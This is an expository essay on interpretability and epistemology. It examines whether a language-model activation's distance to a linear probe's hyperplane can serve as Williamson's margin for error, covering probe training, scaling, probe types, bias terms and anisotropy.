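# Distance to a linear probe's hyperplane as a margin for a language model's internal states

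## Activations, probes and the idea of a margin for error

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a language model, usually to find out whether those numbers carry information about some property, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether the model treats a claim as true. The probe divides the space of possible internal states with a flat boundary, its hyperplane, and classifies each state as having or lacking the property according to which side it falls on. It is natural to read a state's distance from the hyperplane as a margin, so that the farther away the state is, the clearer the case.

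Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people cannot always know which mental conditions they are in, because knowledge needs a margin for error and there is none at the edge of a condition. Lindsey (2026) found in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that several of Anthropic's Claude models sometimes answered questions about their own internal states correctly, though they usually failed. One could therefore ask whether models, too, lose track of their states near the edge. Testing this requires a measure of how close a model is to the edge, which the distance to a probe's hyperplane could provide.

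### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer and each token position, the model has a vector called an activation, written h, which is typically a list of several thousand numbers. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model therefore produces 400 activations.

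At each position, a layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds it to the current vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, the activation at the first word of a sentence cannot reflect how the sentence ends. Experimenters studying a complete statement therefore usually take the activation at its last token.

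Researchers also have to choose which layer to study, and the choice matters. The phrase "the model's internal state" is imprecise unless they specify both a layer and a position. Lindsey recorded activations from the residual stream at a given layer and altered them there. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the introspective behaviours tested responded most to changes about two-thirds of the way through the model, while another responded most to changes at an earlier layer.

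### How a researcher trains a probe

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for whether a model treats a statement as true. She collects 2,000 short statements, half true ("Lima is the capital of Peru.") and half false ("Lima is the capital of Chile."), and labels each one. She runs every statement through the model and saves the activation at the full stop from one layer, such as layer 20. She now has 2,000 labelled vectors and no longer needs the text.

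She then looks for a vector w, with as many entries as h, and a number b such that the probe score w·h + b is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A common method, logistic regression, converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The hyperplane is the set of points where the score is zero. If activations had only two numbers, it would be a line. For example, if w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 1 and is on the "true" side, while (0.5, 1) scores −0.5 and is on the "false" side.

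A quicker way to find w is to subtract one set of activations from another. Lindsey obtained a vector for text in capital letters by recording activations on an all-caps prompt and subtracting those on a control prompt. Similarly, the difference between the mean activations on many true statements and on many false ones gives a usable w for truth.

A probe's success on its training statements proves very little. If each activation has 4,000 entries and there are only 2,000 statements, some hyperplane will almost certainly separate the statements perfectly by label, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random. She therefore tests the probe on statements not used to fit it, preferably about other topics. A probe that learned only which cities go with which countries will do badly on chemistry or arithmetic.

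This procedure has two limits. First, the labels record which statements are true, but she wanted to know which ones the model treats as true, and these differ wherever the model is mistaken. She can reduce the problem by using only facts the model gets right, or by labelling each statement with the model's own answer. Second, held-out accuracy measures only whether activations fall on the correct side of the hyperplane. A probe can classify nearly every new statement correctly even if the distances from its hyperplane don't indicate how close each statement came to being judged the other way.

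### Williamson's argument

Williamson calls a condition luminous if, in every case where it holds, the person in it is in a position to know that it holds. A case is a possible situation with a particular person at a particular time. Roughly, someone is in a position to know something if she will know it once she has done all she can to settle the question. Being in pain, feeling cold and believing something have seemed luminous to many philosophers.

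His example is a slow morning. A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very gradually and feels hot by noon, and all the while she attends as closely as she can to whether she feels cold. Divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, t₀, t₁ and so on up to tₙ. If dawn comes six hours before noon, that makes 21.6 million steps. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets the argument out in four premises:

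- Luminosity: if she feels cold at tᵢ, then at tᵢ she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.
- Beginning: she feels cold at t₀.
- End: she does not feel cold at tₙ.

These cannot all be true. She feels cold at t₀, so by luminosity she knows it at t₀, so by the margin premise she feels cold at t₁. Repeating these two steps leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at t₂, and eventually at tₙ, when by stipulation she does not. The description of the morning stipulates how she feels at t₀ and tₙ, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be false. Williamson keeps the margin premise and concludes that feeling cold is not luminous, meaning that at some moment she feels cold but is not in a position to know it.

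The argument looks like the paradox of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. It differs because the margin premise is compatible with her feeling cold at one moment and not at the next. The premise rules out only her *knowing* that she feels cold at the last moment before the change.

Williamson's reason for this claim is that our powers of discrimination are limited. *Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson 2022), which looks back on the book's origins, describes a row of rods in which the naked eye cannot tell any rod from its neighbours in length, although it easily tells the first from the last. Someone judging whether each rod is shorter than some length will sometimes be right about a rod just under it, but would have wrongly said the same about the next one. Williamson adds that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily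 have been false, a requirement that epistemologists call safety. Srinivasan illustrates it with a prankster who puts a screen showing rain outside a window. The person inside correctly believes that it is raining, but she does not know it, because she would have believed the same a moment after the rain stopped.

The argument needs a condition and a gradual path out of it, but the condition need not involve temperature. In the running case, the condition is that the model treats a statement as true. We can give the model the statement with a passage that supports it, then weaken the passage in small steps until the model treats the statement as false. If the condition were luminous for the model, the same contradiction would follow, provided that the margin premise also holds for the model. That premise is the contested part of the argument even for people.

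### Berker's objection and a reply

In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objected that the argument succeeds only if a person's beliefs about a condition can fail to match it even after ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. Safety forbids believing falsely in a similar case, but it allows the condition to be absent in a similar case where the person no longer believes that it holds. Suppose the woman stops feeling cold and stops believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond. Then she never has a false belief on the matter, so safety is satisfied and the margin premise does not follow. The gap cannot be closed by adding that if she believes she feels cold at one moment, she believes it at the next, because that principle falsely implies that she still believes it at noon.

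Such perfect timing would be a fluke for a belief about the temperature outdoors. Berker argues that it need not be a fluke for a belief about one's own feelings, because feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may be connected by their nature. Brian Weatherson, another critic of Williamson, suggested that a single brain state might be both the feeling and the belief.

Srinivasan replies in two stages. If there is no such bond, it is not enough that the woman happens to stop believing she is cold at the right moment. Creatures like us are disposed to form the same beliefs in very similar situations. For example, someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. So there is a possible case, very like her actual one, in which she feels just as she does when she first stops being cold but still believes that she is cold. Because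 she could be wrong in a case so similar, she did not know that she was cold a millisecond earlier.

For the case where there is a bond, Srinivasan follows Williamson in using degrees of confidence instead of belief. At the last cold moment, the woman is just confident enough to believe that she feels cold. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold, but she is almost as confident that she does. This stricter version of safety rules out knowledge when someone has high confidence in a nearby falsehood, even if that confidence falls short of belief.

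Berker finds the stricter version much too demanding. He imagines a subject whose feeling of cold falls from 50 "freezons" (an invented unit) at dawn to −50 at noon, while their confidence that they feel cold falls in exact proportion from 1 to 0. The subject stops feeling cold and stops believing it at the same moment, at 30 freezons and a confidence of 0.8. Berker thinks it absurd to call this subject unreliable at that boundary. He adds that nobody requires a warning light to change colour in a sudden jump before trusting it. Srinivasan answers with Henrietta, who watches a glass drain and believes that it is at least half empty once her confidence reaches 80%. Just before the halfway mark, she is 79% confident of something false and would sometimes act on it. Srinivasan questions whether she knows it a moment later, when it has become true.

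Intuitions differ here, and the example of the warning light counts somewhat against the stricter requirement. Srinivasan grants that a creature whose confidence jumped from low to high exactly at the edge could be luminous, and claims only that we are not such creatures. This concession is more useful to an experimenter, because it means the margin premise rests partly on an empirical claim about how a subject's confidence behaves near the edge, and we can ask the same question about a machine. Except in designs that route tokens to different sub-networks, a transformer's output probabilities vary continuously with its activations, so they cannot jump. They can still rise very steeply, and we have to measure how steeply.

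The running case is complicated because treating a statement as true is close to believing it. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that the argument may not apply to belief even if it applies to feeling cold. On several theories of self-knowledge, people find out whether they believe a statement by considering whether it is true. Their confidence that they believe it might then jump from 0 to 1 at the point where belief begins, even if their confidence in the statement itself has grown smoothly. De Rizzo admits that the evidence for this picture is indirect. When asked whether it takes a statement to be true, a language model might likewise just evaluate the statement again. Its answer would then match its treatment of the statement very closely without any inspection of an inner state.

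### From the argument to a measure of closeness

Srinivasan calls a case liminal when a condition holds in it but fails in some extremely similar case. For example, a condition might hold whenever someone experiences at least 100 units of a sensation. At exactly 100 units the condition holds, and she may well believe it does, but if Williamson is right she does not know it. At 180 units she may know it easily. On Williamson's argument, then, there is a band just inside the edge where the condition holds but cannot be known. The width of this band depends on how finely the subject discriminates, and is not specified in the argument.

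An experimenter can observe a model's answers but cannot observe its knowledge directly. A true answer inside the band may still fall short of knowledge, so the experimenter should look for errors in closely similar cases. If the model's yes-or-no reports kept switching exactly where the condition ended, across many small variations of the prompt, that would favour the kind of connection Berker describes. It would not satisfy Srinivasan, who would also want to know how confident the model was just past that point.

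The argument depends on what counts as "sufficiently similar". According to Srinivasan, Williamson accepts that judgements about which cases are similar depend partly on judgements about what people know in them. This may be acceptable in philosophy, but an experiment can't test the margin premise if two cases count as close only when error in one destroys knowledge in the other, because no result could then count against it. The experimenter needs to fix a measure of closeness before looking at the reports.

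No one has such a measure for human feelings, and Berker concedes that freezons are a problematic notion. A language model is more accessible because its activations are numbers that a researcher can record, reproduce and alter. A probe's hyperplane is a candidate for the edge. An activation's signed distance from the hyperplane is the probe score divided by the length of w, and its absolute value is the size of the smallest change that would bring the activation to the hyperplane. An activation with a small positive distance would be a liminal case of treating a statement as true.

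A short distance to the hyperplane may still be the wrong kind of closeness. Safety concerns what could easily have happened, and Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that the case for margin principles fails where the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. An activation might lie very close to the hyperplane even though no ordinary change of wording or context would push it across. Distance can serve as Williamson's margin only if short distances correspond to changes that could easily occur in the model.

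Whether distance to a probe's hyperplane can serve as a margin for error depends on how the distance is measured, how it is scaled, and which boundary it is measured to. Straight-line distance weights all directions in activation space equally, though activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A distance of 3 may be large at one layer and negligible at the next, depending on how long the activations are and how widely they spread. The hyperplane is also the boundary of a probe that a researcher fitted to her own labels, and the model may switch from treating a statement as true to treating it as false somewhere else.

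## What the signed distance measures and how probe training fixes it

A signed distance depends on both the model's activation and the hyperplane a researcher fits. Fitting the hyperplane involves many choices, some of which change the distances a great deal while barely affecting how many statements the probe classifies correctly.

### From the probe score to the distance

Moving an activation h changes its probe score, w·h + b, at a rate that depends on the direction of movement. Let u be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. A step of size t along u changes the score by t(w·u). The product w·u is never larger than the length of w, written ‖w‖, and it equals ‖w‖ only when u points the same way as w. The shortest way to bring a positive score down to zero is therefore to move straight against w. Each unit of movement lowers the score by ‖w‖, so the number of units is

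signed distance = (w·h + b) / ‖w‖.

This path meets the hyperplane at a right angle because w is perpendicular to every line in the hyperplane. It ends at h − ((w·h + b)/‖w‖²)w, the point on the hyperplane closest to h.

In the earlier two-number example, w was (2, −1) and b was −0.5, so ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24. The activation (1, 0.5) scored 1, so its signed distance from the hyperplane is about 0.45. The activation (0.5, 1) scored −0.5, so its signed distance is about −0.22. If we multiply w and b by 10, the scores become 10 and −5, but the points that scored zero still score zero, so the hyperplane and the distances don't change.

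Many researchers fit probes with the Python library scikit-learn, whose decision function returns the raw score w·h + b without dividing by ‖w‖. This score is easy to confuse with the signed distance, and the documentation for an old version (0.18), *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, describes it as "the signed distance of that sample to the hyperplane". Omitting the division is often harmless for a single probe, since dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order and their correlation with anything else. The division matters when comparing two layers, two models or two training runs, because each probe has its own ‖w‖.

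### Why log-odds are not a distance

The score of a logistic probe equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the probe assigns to "true". A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of 2 to 88% and a score of 5 to 99.3%. Since the score equals the signed distance times ‖w‖, ‖w‖ is the change in log-odds per unit of distance. An activation at a signed distance of 0.5 gets a probability of 62% if ‖w‖ is 1, and 99.3% if ‖w‖ is 10.

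If true and false statements overlap along w, the data determine ‖w‖, because the probe does best by predicting about 75% where three quarters of the nearby training statements are true. If the hyperplane separates the classes perfectly, the data don't limit ‖w‖. Suppose the training statement closest to the hyperplane scores 1 on the correct side. Its contribution to the logistic loss, which training tries to reduce, is ln(1 + e^(−1)), about 0.31. Multiplying w and b by 10 cuts that to about 0.00005, and every other statement's contribution falls too. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) contains a proof that on separable data the loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no w minimizes the loss.

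Perfect separation is common in probing because activations have many entries. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that for large problems with Gaussian data, no finite logistic fit exists once the ratio of dimensions to examples exceeds a critical value. For balanced labels that are independent of the data, this value is one half. A probe on activations with 4,000 entries could therefore fit nearly 8,000 randomly labelled statements without error. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of distributions.

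If a researcher trains an unpenalized probe on separable data, ‖w‖ keeps growing while the direction of w converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, identifies the limiting direction as that of the maximum-margin separator, the separating hyperplane farthest from the closest examples. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), ‖w‖ grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Training for a million steps instead of a thousand would therefore roughly double both ‖w‖ and the log-odds, even if the hyperplane hardly moved.

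The usual remedy is L2 regularization, or weight decay, which penalizes the squared length of w. scikit-learn does this by default with C = 1.0, where a larger C means a weaker penalty. The penalized problem has a finite solution, but the scale of the log-odds then depends on the penalty. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that on separable data, gradually relaxing a limit on ‖w‖ leads to the same final direction as training longer without a limit. The probe's confidence depends on the researcher's choice of penalty strength or limit in one case, and of training length in the other.

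Dividing by ‖w‖ removes this arbitrary scale, so the signed distance is the better candidate for a margin. The penalty still affects the distance, though, because it also changes the direction of w. Under a very strong penalty, w is close to zero, so every predicted probability is close to one half. Training then moves w towards the activations of true statements and away from those of false ones, giving every statement equal weight. With equal numbers of both, w ends up parallel to the difference between the class means. Under a very weak penalty on separable data, w lies close to the maximum-margin direction, which depends only on the few statements nearest the hyperplane. Changing C moves the probe between these two extremes.

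The same C also gives a weaker penalty at a layer with longer activations, because a shorter w produces the same scores there. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the variance of individual entries differed substantially across layers, which could make comparisons between layers less reliable. The researchers therefore standardize the activations before training the probes, subtracting the training mean from each entry and dividing by its standard deviation. The weights of such a probe give a distance in standardized coordinates. Converting it to a distance in the original activation space requires dividing each entry of w by the standard deviation of the matching activation entry before computing ‖w‖.

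### Where each kind of probe puts its hyperplane

Training a support vector machine (SVM) directly maximizes the margin, which lecture notes from Princeton define as the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example. Statements far from the hyperplane therefore do not affect its position. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), a study of truth probes, groups SVMs with mean-difference probes as "geometry-oriented" and treats logistic regression as statistical, because logistic regression is trained to maximize the probability of the observed labels. SVMs do not produce probabilities, so the study obtained them by fitting a separate curve from SVM scores to labels, a procedure known as Platt scaling.

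A mean-difference probe sets w to the difference between the class means, without optimization, so every statement in a class counts equally. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a coordinate along the line through the two means that is −1 at the negative mean, 0 at the midpoint and 1 at the positive mean. This coordinate is the signed distance from the midpoint hyperplane, divided by half the distance between the means. Braun adds that a larger value can mean a stronger expression of the behaviour only if the model represents the behaviour along that line and encodes its strength as magnitude.

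An LDA probe also starts from the mean difference but multiplies it by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much activations of the same class vary and which entries vary together. This gives less weight to directions in which activations of the same class differ a lot. As Braun notes, the LDA and mean-difference directions coincide when both classes have the same spread and that spread is equal in all directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds the LDA direction when given unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Logistic regression can therefore end up near any of the other three probes, depending on the amount of data and the strength of the penalty.

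Suppose truth varies along one direction in activation space, and an unrelated feature varies along another at an acute angle to it. A statement with a lot of the unrelated feature then also moves slightly along the truth direction. Logistic regression compensates by tilting the hyperplane, which improves classification but turns w away from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the LDA version for held-out statements from the training dataset, where the covariance is known, and the plain mean difference for other datasets.

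In the larger LLaMA-2 models tested, mean-difference probes generalized about as accurately as logistic regression, although adding their directions to a model's activations changed its answers more than adding logistic regression's directions did. With accuracies this similar, the choice of probe matters for measuring distance but not for classification.

### Two activations whose order reverses

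A made-up example with two-number activations shows how much the choice of probe can matter. True statements have a mean activation of (5, 1) and false ones a mean of (−5, −1). Within each class, the two numbers are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 for the first and 1 for the second. The classes are equally common and their midpoint is (0, 0), so b is zero for both probes. We want to know which activation is closer to the boundary, A = (10, 0) or B = (0, 1).

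The difference between the means is (10, 2), which is the w of the mean-difference probe. For the LDA probe, we divide each entry by the corresponding variance, 100 and 1, and get w = (0.1, 2). The accuracies in the table assume that both classes are Gaussian.

| Probe | w | ‖w‖ | Score of A | Score of B | Distance of A | Distance of B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | (0.1, 2) | 2.00 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 87% |
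| Mean-difference | (10, 2) | 10.20 | 100 | 2 | 9.8 | 0.20 | 70% |

Both probes put A and B on the true side, but which of the two is closer to the hyperplane depends on the probe. B is twice as far as A from the LDA probe's hyperplane, while A is about fifty times as far as B from the mean-difference probe's. The two hyperplanes meet at an angle of about 76 degrees.

The disagreement comes from the first number. The class means differ by 10 on it, which is a large Euclidean distance but only one standard deviation. A's value of 10 is half a standard deviation above the true class's mean and one and a half above the false class's mean, so it's fairly weak evidence either way. The class means differ by only 2 on the second number, but that is two standard deviations, and B's value of 1 equals the true class's mean.

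If "close to the edge" means that the activation could almost as well have come from a false statement, the LDA probe orders A and B correctly. Under the stated assumptions, its scores are the correct log-odds, so the probability of truth is 73% for A and 88% for B. Reading the mean-difference score as log-odds would wrongly make A almost certainly true. Braun's coordinate instead measures how far an activation has moved along the line from the typical false statement to the typical true one. It is 1.92 for A and 0.04 for B, so A has moved much farther. The statistics do not determine which of these measures is relevant to the model. Dividing each distance by the activations' spread along w would put the two probes on a common scale but would not change the order within each probe.

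The example exaggerates the practical problem in one respect. Its accuracies of 87% and 70% give a researcher a reason to prefer the LDA probe, but real probes often score much closer together.

### Class proportions and the bias term

So far the midpoint between the classes has been at the origin. In practice, the bias term b, or intercept, determines how far along w the hyperplane sits. A standard LDA probe adds the logarithm of the ratio of true to false training statements to its score, and the fitted intercept in logistic regression includes roughly the same term. This makes sense for guessing labels, because a statement from a mostly true collection is more likely to be true.

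The class-frequency term in b makes less sense when the distance is used as a margin. If the researcher in the example above had used nine true statements for every false one, the LDA score of every activation would rise by ln 9, about 2.2, and the distances of A and B would grow from 0.50 and 1.00 to 1.60 and 2.10. With one true statement for every nine false ones, the distances would fall to −0.60 and −0.10, putting both activations on the false side, even though the model is the same in all three cases. To locate the edge of a state of the model, the researcher should use equal numbers of both classes or remove this term from b.

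A second problem arises when a probe has no bias term, because its hyperplane must then pass through the origin, wherever the activations are. If we add 50 to both numbers of every activation in the example, every mean-difference score rises by 600. The average false statement then lies about 54 units on the true side, and the probe classifies practically every statement as true. Language-model activations tend to have a large common mean, so a threshold of zero is reasonable only if the researcher first subtracts a suitable centre from them.

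Marks and Tegmark always centre their data and then use probes without a bias term. Their statements about cities include one true and one false statement for each city, so the overall mean is also the midpoint between the class means. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used mean-difference probes with a threshold of zero to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. They first subtracted from each activation the mean activation for the same token, so sentences ending in a question mark were centred separately from those ending in a full stop.

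Other work gives the threshold less attention. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) uses probes that distinguish many classes at once and sets b to zero for simplicity. This did not seem to affect the probes' performance, but it could still have moved the boundary between two classes relative to the activations. The online post *How well do truth probes generalise?* defines a probe as a vector whose product with an activation should be larger for true statements, and mostly uses no threshold. Such a probe can rank activations by how "true" they look, but it has no hyperplane to measure distance from.

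Li and Kim's results give a rough idea of how much a fixed threshold can reduce accuracy. The probe's accuracy at the zero threshold was generally lower than accuracy on a standard test of whether a model assigns more probability to the grammatical sentence in a matched pair. When they instead measured how often the probe scored the grammatical sentence above its partner, accuracy ranged from 13.4 percentage points below the probability test to 6.89 points above it, and larger models tended to do better. Comparing two scores from the same probe cancels b, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect the result. The threshold may not explain all of the difference between the two probe accuracies, however, because the sentences in a pair share most of their words, and comparing them also cancels much irrelevant variation.

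Centring activations on their overall mean also makes the distances depend on class proportions. With nine true statements for every false one, the overall mean in the two-number example is (4, 0.8) instead of the origin. The hyperplane of a mean-difference probe without a bias term passes through that point, which changes the distances of A and B from 9.8 and 0.20 to 5.7 and −3.9. An excess of true statements therefore makes this probe classify fewer activations as true, whereas it makes the LDA probe classify more as true. Centring on the midpoint of the two class means, as Braun does, avoids the shift.

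The choice of centre would matter a great deal in the experiment with the gradually weakened passage. If the researcher centred that series of activations on its own mean, the scores would necessarily average zero, and the hyperplane would cut through the series no matter where the model's treatment of the statement changed. She should instead compute the centre from the training statements and keep it fixed.

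### How much probes of equal accuracy differ

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, provide direct evidence on how much boundary placement can vary among equally accurate classifiers. They froze pretrained networks that turn images or text into vectors, then trained linear classifiers on the vectors. Their datasets included handwritten digits, chest X-rays and film reviews. They measured the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the two highest class scores by the length of the gap's gradient, which is the rate at which the gap changes as the vector moves. For a linear classifier, this is the absolute value of the signed distance, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

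They also ran a search from each vector, taking small steps that raised the score of the second-placed class. The search stayed within a fixed radius of the starting point and stopped when the predicted label changed or it ran out of steps. The main outcome was the share of examples whose label the search changed.

To isolate the effect of the boundary, they trained several classifiers on the same vectors, data and settings, varying only the random starting weights. On film reviews represented by BERT, an early language model, the classifiers' accuracies matched to two decimal places, but the share of changed labels differed by as much as 33 percentage points. For one pair of networks that represented film posters and plot summaries together, the share differed by 59 points while accuracy differed by only 2. The effect was smaller on X-rays represented by one image network, where the share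 differed by 6 points.

These figures probably overstate how much the distance varies. Each search step was proportional to the target class's weight vector, so the search moved farther per step when that vector was longer and could change more labels in the same number of steps, even if the boundary was in the same place. A logistic loss with an L2 penalty also has a single minimum, so classifiers trained all the way to it would agree whatever their starting weights. Gemou and colleagues stopped training based on validation accuracy, which can happen well before the minimum. Researchers whose solver runs to convergence should see much less of this variation.

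She would still have to choose a penalty. When Gemou and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, the mean distance to the boundary shifted across datasets while accuracy stayed nearly unchanged. The search could change fewer labels for classifiers with larger mean distances. This suggests that the distances were informative about how hard a prediction was to change, even though they depended partly on the penalty.

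Equally accurate probes can give such different distances because accuracy depends only on scores at real activations. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal because both respond to the same feature of the text. Every real activation then has the form (t, t). The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give it a score of t, so the three probes agree on every label and even on the log-odds, and held-out testing on real activations can't distinguish them. Yet their distances are 1.00t, 1.41t and 0.28t.

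When activations have more entries than there are training statements, many combinations of entries behave like this within the training data. An L2 penalty picks the shortest weight vector that gives the same scores, here (0.5, 0.5), which gives the largest distance. Without a penalty, ordinary gradient descent never changes any part of the starting weights that has no effect on the training scores. Random starting weights can therefore shorten every distance without changing training accuracy. Starting the weights at zero avoids this.

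Gemou and colleagues used a linear SVM as a reference because it gives a standard boundary for a given set of vectors. Across datasets, the search could generally change more labels for classifiers closer to the SVM, and it moved the vectors a shorter distance. For handwritten digits, the gap between a classifier's average margin and the SVM's had a rank correlation of −0.97 with the share of changed labels. A common reference makes distances from different training runs easier to compare, but the SVM's position depends on the training examples nearest the boundary, which are also the most likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

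### Where the perpendicular lands

The example with two equal entries also shows why the closest point on the hyperplane may not be a realistic state. For the probe with weights (1, 0), the closest point to (t, t) is (0, t), which no text produces because the two entries are always equal. For the weights (0.5, 0.5), the closest point is (0, 0), whose entries are equal. A penalty helps by keeping the perpendicular within the directions in which the training activations vary. But real activations may fill only a small or curved part of the space those directions span, so the closest point can still be one that no text produces.

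Gemou and colleagues call the presence of real examples nearby "local support" and measure it by the distance from a vector to its 20th-nearest neighbour in the target class. Some of their searches crossed the boundary but ended far from any real examples of the target class. On held-out examples, distance to the boundary predicted whether a search would succeed much better than a classifier's accuracy or loss did. Adding local support improved the predictions further, and the results changed little when they used the 5th, 10th or 50th neighbour instead.

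In the study's datasets, the share of examples that reached a well-supported region rose and fell closely with the share whose label changed at all. Easy crossings therefore usually went with realistic destinations, and the findings do not imply that crossings into empty regions are the norm. The study also has limited bearing on language-model probes. Its linear classifiers make the system's final decision, so the prediction changes at their boundary by definition, whereas nothing in a language model has to depend on which side of a researcher's hyperplane an activation falls.

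If no prompt can produce the foot of the perpendicular from an activation to the hyperplane, the foot is not a case that could easily have occurred, however close it is to the activation. This is a serious problem for using the distance as a margin for error. An experimenter can check for it by comparing the foot's distance to the nearest recorded activations with the usual distance between neighbouring activations. She can also measure how far small changes to the prompt move an activation, and how much of that movement is along w. If ordinary rewording moves the activation by 2 units but changes its signed distance by only 0.01, then a signed distance of 0.5 is a wide margin.

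## Anisotropy and whitening

Whether a signed distance of 0.5 is a wide margin depends on how much activations ordinarily vary along w. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others. They also tend to share a large mean, so they all point roughly the same way from the origin. Researchers call both features anisotropy, but the two affect the distance to a hyperplane differently. A fitted bias term cancels the shared mean. Uneven variance is harder to handle, because it requires deciding whether a distance of 0.5 should count the same in a direction where activations barely vary as in one where they vary a lot.

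### Measurements of anisotropy

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired activations. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Kawin Ethayarajh used this measure in 2019 to compare three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found high similarity even between unrelated words. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel drew attention to what researchers now call rogue dimensions, a few vector entries that dominate the variance. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found them in wav2vec2, a transformer for speech. Random pairs had an average similarity of 0.46, and in every layer after the input, one entry had a mean several orders of magnitude above the next highest.

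Recent language models can be more extreme. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models on sentences in ten languages. They also counted the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most) needed to cover 98% of the variance. The figures below come from the layer where each model's representations of different languages overlapped most.

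| Model | Average cosine similarity | Components covering 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the common mean more directly, by dividing the length of the average activation by the average length of an activation. If all activations had the same length, the average cosine similarity would be the square of this ratio. With a similarity of 0.99, the average activation would then be 99.5% as long as a typical one, and individual activations would differ from it by about a tenth of their length.

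OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity, but OPT's variance is spread over thousands of components, while nearly all of Qwen3's is in two. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor measure of how evenly activations vary around their mean. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also uses IsoScore, which measures only the evenness of the variance and doesn't change if every activation shifts by the same amount. This kind of measure is more useful for distances to a hyperplane.

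The results also depend on which vectors one records. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the updates single layers add to a Llama model's residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of its 4,096 dimensions. *Lost in State Space* (2026) studied Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Mamba's final internal states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens of each sentence instead gave a similarity of 0.453.

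The directions with the most variance need not carry information about the concept being probed. Holmström and colleagues trained logistic probes to identify the language of a text, using either the components that cover 98% of the variance or the remaining ones. At the layers where two components covered that much variance, probes on those two did no better than guessing, while probes on the rest were 96–99% accurate. Ten languages are hard to separate in two dimensions, but the probes should still have beaten chance if those dimensions carried much information about language.

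A concept's hyperplane may therefore cut across directions in which activations barely vary. For example, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and an average variance of 1 per dimension, two components might each account for 49% of the total variance. The standard deviation would then be about 45 along each of those two and about 0.14 along a typical other direction. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 would be about 3.5 standard deviations in a typical direction but only about 0.01 along a dominant component.

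### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) traces anisotropy to self-attention, the operation that lets each layer draw on other positions in the text. Some earlier work attributed anisotropy to rare words, but the study also found it in models that take characters into account and in transformers trained on other kinds of data. During training, the two sets of vectors that self-attention compares drifted along a shared direction. This makes their dot products large, which allows attention to concentrate on a few positions.

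Other researchers have proposed different causes of anisotropy, including the training objective and Adam, a standard optimization algorithm. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute and adds evidence about word frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the input vectors of common tokens moved less during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and average movement. In two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues also found that a few directions extracted from activations captured an unusually large share of the training gradients, which suggests that training amplifies those directions.

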